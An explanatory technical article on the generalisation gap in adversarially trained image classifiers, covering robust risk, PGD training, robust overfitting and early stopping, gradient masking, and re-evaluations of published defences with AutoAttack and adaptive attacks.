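# The generalisation gap in adversarial training and adversarial testing, compared with i.i.d. test sets

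## What an i.i.d. test set measures and what an adversary changes

Generalisation is how well a trained model handles examples it did not learn from. Researchers measure it by holding back part of their data, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the model's score on the training examples and its score on the held-back ones. For an image classifier on a well-studied dataset, this gap may be about five percentage points. It can be far larger when an adversary may alter each input slightly before the model classifies it. Adversarial training, which trains a model on altered inputs, makes the model harder to fool, but the benefit carries over poorly to new examples. A network can learn to withstand attacks on all of its training images and still misclassify more than half of the test images when those are attacked.

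Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning. Around 2004, researchers noted that spammers could get past a simple filter by adding "good" words to their messages. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) brought the subject to deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image and found one for every image they tried, usually too small to notice. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

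### What held-out examples measure

Let D be the probability distribution that produces inputs x with their correct labels y, and let f be a classifier. Its standard risk is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong:

standard risk(f) = P[ f(x) ≠ y ], with (x, y) drawn from D

Standard accuracy is one minus the standard risk. Researchers can't compute either exactly because they don't know D, so they estimate them from a sample. An i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test set consists of examples drawn independently from the same distribution as the training examples and kept out of training. The share of these examples that the model gets wrong is an unbiased estimate of its standard risk, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true error rate and n is the number of examples. Training accuracy isn't guaranteed to be unbiased, because training fits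 the model to the same examples used to measure it.

Most of the results on adversarial generalisation come from one dataset, CIFAR-10, which holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with exactly 1,000 randomly selected test images per class. Fixing the class counts departs slightly from independent sampling, but this doesn't affect the argument here. With 10,000 test images, a classifier that is right 95% of the time has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so the random choice of test images is unlikely to explain a gap of even two points, let alone fifty.

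### Why a low average error says little about chosen inputs

Standard risk is the average loss over the data distribution, so a failure can be rare enough to have little effect on it. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) contrasts it with worst-case risk, the highest loss on any input that the distribution can produce. Random sampling estimates the average well but is nearly useless for finding the maximum, which might occur on an input that no sample of practical size would contain.

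Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be so improbable that a test set never includes them, yet so densely scattered that one lies next to almost every test image, as the rational numbers lie among the reals. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates this with a toy classifier that separates positive from negative numbers, answering correctly for every irrational number and wrongly for every rational one. A number drawn at random from the real line is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier has a perfect test score. But an adversary who can move the number by even a tiny distance can always reach a rational one.

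Real networks can fail without such a strange structure. Even a linear classifier can, as *Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Mądry, Lala and colleagues, 2018) shows in a line of algebra. Suppose the classifier computes a score w·x and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. An adversary who may change each coordinate of x by at most ε lowers the score most by moving every coordinate by the full ε against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Random noise that moves each coordinate up or down by ε mostly cancels out, and typically shifts the score by only ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so if every weight has size 1, the adversary can move the score by 3,072ε, while the noise typically moves it by about 55ε. For an input with a score of 1,000ε, noise would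 have to shift the score by about 18 standard deviations to change the answer, but the adversary can shift it about three times as far as necessary.

Szegedy and colleagues measured the same contrast on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. One of their small networks had a test error of 1.64%. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused 5%. The errors therefore depend on the direction of the change, and a test set of unaltered or randomly disturbed images will almost never contain a change in that direction.

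Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that adversarial examples are compatible with good generalisation in the ordinary sense, as long as they have low probability under D. A model with 95% test accuracy is still right on about 95% of fresh images from D. Resistance to an adversary is a stronger property and needs its own definition.

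### Robust risk and the perturbation set

The definition starts from a perturbation set B(x), which contains every altered version of x that the adversary may submit, along with x itself. Schmidt and colleagues define the robust risk as the probability that at least one member of the set fools the classifier:

robust risk(f) = P[ f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in B(x) ], with (x, y) drawn from D

Robust accuracy is one minus the robust risk. It cannot exceed standard accuracy, because the adversary can always leave x unchanged.

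The usual perturbation sets are balls around x, and they differ in how they measure distance:

ℓ∞ ball: all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i

ℓ2 ball: all x′ with √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² ) ≤ ε

An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each value but lets the adversary change all of them at once. An ℓ2 limit caps the combined size of the changes, so a large change to one value leaves less room to change the others. For example, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an adversary could change a single value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by about 0.009 each. Under either limit, every value in the altered image must stay within the permitted range.

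The standard setting on CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 8/255. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The adversary may raise or lower each value by up to 8, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. People barely notice such a change. The task becomes meaningless if ε is too large. On a scale from 0 to 1, an adversary who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. The definition of robust risk keeps the label y fixed, which makes sense only while ε is too small to change what the picture shows.

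Robust risk is still an average over examples drawn from D. The adversary cannot choose the image, only how to change it within B(x). Robust risk is therefore milder than worst-case risk, and researchers can estimate it on the same 10,000 test images, with a sampling error of about half a point for a robust accuracy near 46%. Checking a single image is harder, because most of its 3,072 values have 17 possible levels, which gives up to 17 to the power 3,072 permitted variants. Experimenters have to search among these variants because they cannot try them all.

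### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

The search needs a quantity to push on, and the count of mistakes is too coarse for that. Researchers use a loss L(θ, x, y) instead, a smooth measure of how badly a network with parameters θ does on x when the right answer is y. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the adversary inside the average:

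minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of allowed changes δ. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. In practice the average is over the training set, since D is unknown.

For the inner problem Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent, or PGD. It begins at a random point inside the perturbation set and repeats one step:

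xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y) ) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each of the 3,072 values, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. Taking only its sign moves every value by the same amount α. The projection Π then returns any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted one. For the red value of 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2, suppose the random start is 105 and the gradient is positive. The first step gives 107. The second gives 109, which lies outside the interval from 92 to 108, and the projection sets it back to 108. For an ℓ2 ball the projection shrinks the whole change δ to length ε whenever it has grown longer. (The name is a misnomer, as Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, remarks: the procedure climbs the loss, so it is gradient ascent.)

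For each batch of training images, adversarial training runs PGD against the current network and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Danskin's theorem justifies the update when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, so the case for the method rests on the observation that the adversarial training loss does fall. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) puts the computing time at 3 to 30 times that of ordinary training.

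PGD is also used as a test. Uesato and colleagues point out that held-out loss is an unbiased estimate of expected risk, whereas the loss under any particular attack can only underestimate the true adversarial risk, because the attack may miss a change that would have worked. A reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

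Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images to see whether a better attack might go much further. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that attacks using only gradients would not do much better, but granted that isolated points of higher loss could exist. Later researchers mostly rely on AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, to lower the risk of missing adversarial examples.

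### Three gaps that share a name

The following CIFAR-10 accuracies from *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) show why the phrase "generalisation gap" causes confusion.

| Accuracy | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, training set | 100% | 100% |
| Standard, test set | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Robust, training set | not given | 100% |
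| Robust, test set | 3.5% | 45.8% |

These figures are from 2019. They help clarify the definitions but are long out of date as a record of what models can do. Three of them (95.2%, 87.3% and 45.8%) already appear in Mądry and colleagues' work, and a 2021 survey by Bai and colleagues lists several methods with more than 60% robust accuracy on the same dataset.

The normally trained network has an ordinary train-test gap of 100 − 95.2 = 4.8 points.

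The robust generalisation gap is a model's robust accuracy on the training set minus its robust accuracy on the test set. Both accuracies are measured under attack, and only the images differ. The adversarially trained network has a gap of 100 − 45.8 = 54.2 points, more than eleven times the ordinary gap.

The standard-to-robust gap is a single model's standard test accuracy minus its robust test accuracy, measured on the same images without and with the attack. By this measure, adversarial training helps a great deal, reducing the gap from 91.7 points after normal training (95.2 − 3.5) to 41.5 points (87.3 − 45.8).

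The accuracy lost to adversarial training is the standard test accuracy of the normally trained network minus that of the adversarially trained one, 95.2% − 87.3% = 7.9 percentage points. Neither network is attacked at test time.

For a single model, the robust generalisation gap equals the ordinary train-test gap, plus the standard-to-robust gap on the test set, minus the standard-to-robust gap on the training set. For the adversarially trained network, that is 12.7 + 41.5 − 0 = 54.2 points. The attack lowers this network's accuracy by 41.5 points on test images, but not at all on training images from the same source.

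A small robust generalisation gap is not good news by itself, because a network that fails under attack on nearly all training and test images also has almost no gap. Raghunathan and colleagues' normally trained network is probably an example. They give no robust training accuracy for it, but the figure is probably close to zero, since Szegedy and colleagues could fool their own networks on every training image. A large gap can appear only when a network resists attacks on many of its training images, so the gap means little without the robust training and test accuracies.

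Researchers use the word "gap" in all three cases but are inconsistent about which one concerns generalisation. Schmidt and colleagues use "generalisation gap" for the difference between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, use it for the difference between the two kinds of model on unperturbed test data, which is the accuracy cost. The two papers therefore concern different quantities, although their titles seem to disagree about whether more data helps. Raghunathan and colleagues also mean standard accuracy when they write that adversarial training hurts generalisation, and they set robust generalisation aside as a different objective. Readers in other fields can easily miss the distinction. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI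 Security Institute, cites Raghunathan and colleagues for the statement that adversarial training can generalise poorly, but does so in a passage about removing worst-case behaviour, where most readers would think of robustness.

The table's figures come from the end of training, but robust test accuracy can peak earlier and then fall while robust training accuracy still rises, which is called robust overfitting. The table also covers only test-time attacks from the family used in training. An unseen attack comes from outside that family, such as an ℓ2 change or a rotation applied to the inputs of a network trained against ℓ∞ changes. For language models, no simple ball describes what a hostile user might type, so experimenters usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack obtains the forbidden behaviour.

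A gap of 54.2 points could have several causes. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that the network was not too simple, since it reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set. That is a fair argument, though fitting 50,000 images under attack doesn't show that the network can represent the right rule for all images. The training set may have been too small to identify a robust rule that a larger one would reveal. The network may have memorised its perturbed training images instead of learning something that transfers to new ones. PGD may have missed successful attacks, and since a weak attack inflates robust accuracy on both training and test images, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one. Classifying under attack may also be a harder task, with a more intricate boundary between the classes.

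## Training experiments that track accuracy on training and test data

The gap of 54.2 points on CIFAR-10 is a single measurement from the end of training. To find out when such a gap develops, researchers measure the network's accuracy on training and test images after every epoch (one pass through the training set) and plot the two together.

Mądry and colleagues' curves showed the loss falling on attacked training images. Schmidt and colleagues added the test set to the picture. On MNIST, the robust test error stayed close to the robust training error, and the network ended with a robust test accuracy of around 90%. On CIFAR-10 the two curves came apart. A wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, learned to withstand the attack on its whole training set but on only 47% of the test images, which was then the best published result. Its standard test accuracy was about 87%,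 so most of the failure appeared only under attack. (The paper calls the 87% an error, but a ten-class classifier with that error would barely beat guessing.)

Adversarial training doesn't always generalise badly, and the outcome depends on the data. MNIST may be unusually easy because most of its pixels are almost pure black or pure white, so a network can remove small changes by rounding pixel values.

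### Robust test accuracy peaks early

Schmidt and colleagues focused mainly on accuracy at the end of training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked accuracy during training and found that accuracy on adversarial test examples rose and then fell.

Rice and colleagues trained more than 75 networks. For the main CIFAR-10 experiment, which replicated Mądry and colleagues' setup, they trained a wide residual network for 200 epochs against ten steps of PGD with ε = 8/255, and measured its robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) on training and test images throughout. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after epoch 100, then rose 8.2 points to 51.4% by the end, while robust training error kept falling. They named this robust overfitting.

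Sampling noise of about half a point can't explain a rise of that size, and the same thing happened on every dataset tested. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and ImageNet has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In the table, "best" is the checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) with the lowest robust test error, and "end" is an average over the last five epochs.

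| Dataset | Perturbation set | Robust test error, best | Robust test error, end | Rise (points) | Standard test error, best → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 | 10.2% → 10.0% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 | 7.2% → 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 | 13.9% → 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 | 11.3% → 11.0% |
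| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 | 47.3% → 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 | 37.5% → 39.9% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 | 37.0% → 50.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, radius unclear | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 | 40.1% → 63.2% |

The ImageNet rows need some caution. Rice and colleagues took two published robust models and kept training them at a low learning rate, rather than training from scratch. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five epochs in the ℓ∞ case. The direction is clear, but 22.8 is a rough figure. The paper gives three values for the ℓ2 radius: 76/255 in its tables, 128/255 in the text and 3 in an appendix. The published conference version repeats the first two. The appendix is probably right, because it describes attack steps of size 0.5, and a single step of that size would overshoot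 a radius of 76/255. Since 3 equals 765/255, the tables may have dropped the final 5.

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, standard test error fell slightly while robust test error rose, so anyone tracking only unperturbed test images would have thought training was going well. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, the gap between standard and robust test error grew from 29.3 percentage points at the best checkpoint to 38.0 at the end of training.

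In the main experiment, most of the network's weakness to attack was present before robust overfitting began. At its best checkpoint, the network misclassified 43.2% of test images under attack, compared with 13.9% without one. Robust overfitting then lowered test accuracy under attack by 8.2 points.

In normal training, by contrast, practitioners usually train for as long as they can, because test loss tends to keep improving even after the network has fitted every training example. They also save the best checkpoint, but Rice and colleagues point out that it tends to come at the end of training. The normally trained network in Raghunathan and colleagues' table had fitted 100% of its training images and still classified 95.2% of test images correctly, so a complete fit is not harmful in itself. Normal training can still overfit, however. Lin's *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of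 Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues that overfitting in both normal and adversarial training involves excessive memorisation of particular training patterns.

### The learning-rate drop

The best checkpoint on CIFAR-10 came just after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network's weights. Rice and colleagues kept the rate at 0.1 for the first 100 epochs, then cut it to 0.01, and to 0.001 at epoch 150. After the first cut, error fell suddenly on both training and test images. Test error soon began to rise again, and most of the increase came shortly after that.

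This timing suggests that the sudden cut in the learning rate might be to blame, but robust overfitting also appeared with gentler schedules. These were a linear decrease, a cosine curve, small steps over 500 epochs, and a cyclic schedule that raised the rate before lowering it. The curves became smoother, but none of the schedules reached an error as low as the sudden cut did. Moving the cut to an earlier epoch didn't help either. Lowering the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 slightly improved the best robust test error of a smaller network, from 46.7% to 46.0%, but overfitting still followed.

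On SVHN, the learning rate started at 0.01, which was already low, and overfitting began before the rate was cut. With ℓ2 attacks, robust test error started rising after the ninth epoch. Overfitting therefore seems to depend more on having a low learning rate than on lowering it during training. A plausible reason is that large updates keep disturbing the weights, which stops the network from fitting the fine detail of individual training images.

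A short schedule can also hide robust overfitting, so an experiment that shows none may have ended before it could develop. Rice and colleagues trained one set of networks against FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step. With a cyclic schedule of 50 epochs, training ended at a robust test error of 53.2%, about as good as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run (53.7%). With too many epochs, overfitting returned.

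### Early stopping and its competitors

One remedy is early stopping, which means using the version of the network from the epoch at which it did best on held-out images. Early stopping mattered a great deal for earlier comparisons between methods.

TRADES, an algorithm from 2019, adds a loss term that encourages the same prediction on an image and its perturbed version. Its reported robust test error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, which researchers generally saw as a substantial advance over plain adversarial training. Most of this apparent progress came from the choice of when to stop training. When Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code to the end, its error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6%. They then stopped plain adversarial training at its own best checkpoint and got an error of 42.3%, slightly better than the reported TRADES result on the same type of network and under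 the same 20-step attack. Under their own, somewhat stronger attack, the error was 43.2% for plain training and 45.0% for TRADES.

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on CIFAR-10 using a wide residual network, taking the best checkpoint in each case and averaging over three runs. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.96% for plain adversarial training, 51.88% for TRADES and 52.10% for the stronger of the paper's own two methods. That method's standard accuracy was 82.80%, against 87.49% for plain adversarial training, so it is hard to call it a clear improvement.

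Stopping training at the lowest test error uses the test set to choose the network, so the test set no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the error. Rice and colleagues tested how much this mattered by setting aside 1,000 training images as a validation set and using only those to choose the checkpoint. The chosen network had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that was best on the test set, so choosing on the test set had introduced very little bias. A sample of 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is too large to rank similar checkpoints but small enough to find roughly where robust accuracy peaks.

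They also tried the usual methods for reducing overfitting on this smaller network, an 18-layer residual network. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties discourage large weights. Cutout blanks out a random patch of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The method in the last row of the table adds images labelled by another classifier, so it also increases the amount of training data.

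| Method | Robust test error, best checkpoint | Robust test error, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with a validation set | 46.7% | 46.9% (chosen checkpoint) |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra images with machine-made labels | 40.2% | 47.1% |

(The main table of the paper gives the rise for the ℓ2 penalty as 55.2 points, and the published version repeats this. It is a copying slip, since 55.2 − 46.4 = 8.8. An appendix has the correct rise of 8.8 but lists the final error as 51.4%, which doesn't fit with it.)

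None of the methods beat early stopping when training ran to the end. The network still overfitted with weak penalties. Strong penalties removed the overfitting, but the training and test curves then matched almost perfectly only because the network performed worse on both sets, so the small robust generalisation gap was not an improvement.

Combining early stopping with cutout or mixup barely changed the best result. Only the extra images made a large difference, and early stopping was still necessary with them because robust test error kept fluctuating by nearly ten points after training had converged.

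### Larger networks help and longer training hurts

As deep networks grow, their test error often falls, then rises, then falls again, so the largest networks do best. This pattern is called double descent, and it differs from the classical statistical prediction that a model with too much capacity will overfit.

Under adversarial training, longer training and larger networks have different effects on robust test error, although both let a network fit its data more closely. Rice and colleagues trained wide residual networks of different widths and found double descent in robust test error as width increased, with the second fall starting at a width factor of about 5. Doubling the width factor from 10 to 20, the largest their hardware could handle, lowered robust test error from 43.2% to 41.8% at the best checkpoint and from 51.4% to 48.8% at the end of training. But at every width, robust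 test error was higher at the end of training than at the best checkpoint.

They showed that the two effects are separate but didn't explain why. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, offer one possible reason. For each of four network designs, they trained 60 models, using six methods and ten random seeds per method. They then counted the training images that all 60 models got wrong when each was at its peak robust accuracy. There were 8,979 for a small design and 1,559 for the largest. If they are right, a larger network can use more of the training images to learn patterns that also hold up on new images under attack. Training for more epochs doesn't give a network that ability and only increases the pressure to fit the images it couldn't learn properly, which it may be able to do only by memorising them.

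### Gaps measured in 2025 and 2026

Robust overfitting still occurs. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a widely used modern recipe. Its robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108 and then declined, much as in 2020. When they varied ε from 2/255 to 8/255, the decline was more severe for larger ε and much less pronounced at 2/255. That fits with what happens in normal training, which is adversarial training with ε = 0.

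In 2026, Lee and Chung found the same early peak in plain PGD training. They also trained networks to copy the outputs of an adversarially trained "teacher", a method meant to reduce overfitting. It did so when the teacher was an early checkpoint, but it made the decline worse when the teacher was an overfitted checkpoint from the end of training. Students of some highly robust teachers from other research groups also overfitted badly.

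Other methods seem to avoid the decline. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, describes a version of adversarial training in which the attacker and the network pursue different objectives. The method's last checkpoint was about as good as its best one, and clearly better than the last checkpoints of the older methods. But its best checkpoint was only comparable to theirs, so the method gave roughly what early stopping already gives.

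The peak robust accuracy of plain adversarial training has hardly changed. Rice and colleagues measured 56.8% against ten-step PGD for a wide residual network. Six years later, Wang and colleagues measured 55.81% for the same kind of network at its best checkpoint, with the same number of PGD steps.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, report the robust test accuracy and the generalisation gap for eight methods on a wide residual network, all under ten-step PGD. Adding the two figures gives the robust training accuracy.

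| Dataset | ε | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Robust generalisation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 64.0–68.2% | 56.3–61.9% | 2.9–10.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 40.1–49.1% | 32.1–37.3% | 3.1–15.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 56.4–64.2% | 43.6–47.9% | 8.7–19.7 |

The gap on CIFAR-10 is now at most 10.4 points, down from 54.2, mainly because these networks no longer fit their training sets under attack. Their training accuracy is below 70% instead of 100%, which leaves much less room for a gap. Some of the reduction is real progress, since robust test accuracy is some 10 to 16 points higher than the 45.8% in Raghunathan and colleagues' table, although the 45.8% may come from a stronger attack.

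The training schedule probably explains part of this. Luo and colleagues trained the CIFAR networks for 100 epochs and first cut the learning rate at epoch 80, so robust overfitting had only 20 epochs at a lower rate to develop, compared with 100 in Rice and colleagues' experiments. Plain PGD training is also missing from the comparison, and the smallest gaps come from the paper's own method, which is designed to reduce them. The figures are useful for today's specialised methods but don't show that the gap has closed for ordinary adversarial training.

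The experiments also show that the gap is a poor way to rank networks, because a less robust network can have a smaller gap. When trained on CIFAR-10 with adversarial weight perturbation, one of the eight methods, the older VGG-16 network had a gap of 3.5 points and a robust accuracy of 46.0% under AutoAttack. The wide residual network had a larger gap, 6.9 points, but a higher robust accuracy, 51.9%.

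### Different explanations for the same curves

Learning curves show that the gap exists and when it opens. They can also rule out some explanations, such as the network having learned to resist only a weak attack. This happens in FGSM training, where it is known as catastrophic overfitting: the network resists the single-step attack, but a stronger attack breaks it even on the training images. Rice and colleagues distinguish this from robust overfitting, in which training and testing use the same attack and robust accuracy falls only on test images. The problem therefore lies in how the network generalises from one set of images to another.

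Learning curves record only accuracy, so they can't show why the network generalises badly. According to Wei and colleagues, the network gradually stops using features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, because these features hinder further reductions in training loss. Lee and Chung blame the memorisation of images that the network can't learn robustly. Under either explanation, robust training accuracy should keep rising while robust test accuracy peaks and then falls. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews other possible causes, including a shortage of training data, limits on what networks can express, and instability in training.

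## Re-tests that show when a measured gap is wrong

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss perturbations that would have worked. Standard accuracy doesn't have this error because it is measured without an attack, so a weak attack can only make the gap between the two look too small.

A measured gap can be too small by tens of percentage points. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) re-tested a CIFAR-10 network with a standard accuracy of 81.30%. Its accuracy was 79.67% under an improved version of PGD, which implies a gap of 1.6 points. Under four attacks together, its accuracy fell to 40.22%, so the gap was at least 41.1 points.

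### Gradient masking

That network was easy to fool, but PGD failed to find perturbations that worked because the network's gradients didn't lead to them. This is called gradient masking.

One cause is simple arithmetic. A classifier computes a raw score zᵢ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ. For the usual loss, −log p_y, the gradient is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ, with the sum over the wrong classes

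When p_y is very close to 1, every term is close to zero. Suppose two classes have scores of 3 and 1, so the first has a probability of 0.88. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes no prediction, and the same perturbations still fool the network. But the second class now has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero at the usual computer precision, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein checked this explanation by dividing the scores of the network above by a constant, and ordinary PGD then gave a much more accurate result.

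Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which a defence (any method meant to make a network robust) can mask gradients, and found a way around each:

- Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real network forwards but uses a smooth approximation of that step to compute the gradient.
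- Some defences add randomness, so the gradient from one random draw is a poor guide to the next. The attacker averages over many draws.
- Some defences run a long chain of computations, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the input in terms of other variables to avoid the chain.

They also listed five warning signs that a gradient attack isn't working properly: a one-step attack does better than an iterative one; an attack without access to gradients does better than one with access; an attack with no size limit still fails on some images; random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none; or a larger radius doesn't make the attack more successful.

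Researchers then began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that the list doesn't cover every form of masking, so a defence that passes may still be unsound.

### Three rounds of re-tests

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and their attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. One defence, which randomly resizes and pads ImageNet images, had kept accuracy at 32.8% under the strongest attack in its original evaluation. Under the new attack, its accuracy fell to zero. PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean up images before classifying them, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 46% to 9%.

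Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones. Even when it was combined with adversarial training, its accuracy fell from 80% to 30% on re-testing. That is worse than adversarial training alone, because the masked gradients had also weakened the attack used in training. The two defences that withstood re-testing were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy, while the other kept only 15% at about half the radius.

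These attacks required an expert to study each defence. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without adjusting it, and built AutoAttack from four parts:

- The first is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point so far.
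- The second runs the same procedure with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This divides the lead of the correct class over its closest rival by the distance between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so large scores can't hide the gradient. AutoAttack uses a version that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, instead of the highest loss within a fixed radius.
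- The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, on 49 published models without random components. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points.

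Most corrections were modest, but some reversed the ranking of methods. Mądry and colleagues' network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. A network by Zhang and Xu fell from 68.7% to 36.45%, so a defence that had seemed more than 20 points better than plain adversarial training turned out to be worse.

By 2020 researchers were testing most new defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and got around all of them. They picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't show that every published defence fails.

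One of the thirteen was a group of networks trained to make diverse predictions. The paper proposing it reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the original ten-step attack one change at a time:

| Attack | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
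| A second, different kind of attack added | 5% |
| Second attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Nothing in this defence seemed designed to mask gradients. The original attack had mostly just stopped too early.

Some defences kept part of their accuracy when re-tested. One of them, which blends each image with others before classifying it, fell from about 57% to 43.9%. The same network scored 42.5% without the blending, so the defence had added almost nothing. Another reported result, over 75% accuracy on MNIST against an adversary who could change 55 pixels, was implausible even before the re-test, because changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit.

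### What a fixed ensemble misses

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so tiny changes to the input make the network's output jump. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%, almost entirely through Square Attack, while FAB found no adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, which reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. The two teams may have tested different networks, but the contrast suggests that much of the remaining 18.50% was false robustness too.

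Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic procedure can replace an attack designed for the specific defence being tested. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, which is largely consistent with that conclusion. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, allows for both views. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the lowest accuracy known from any attack.

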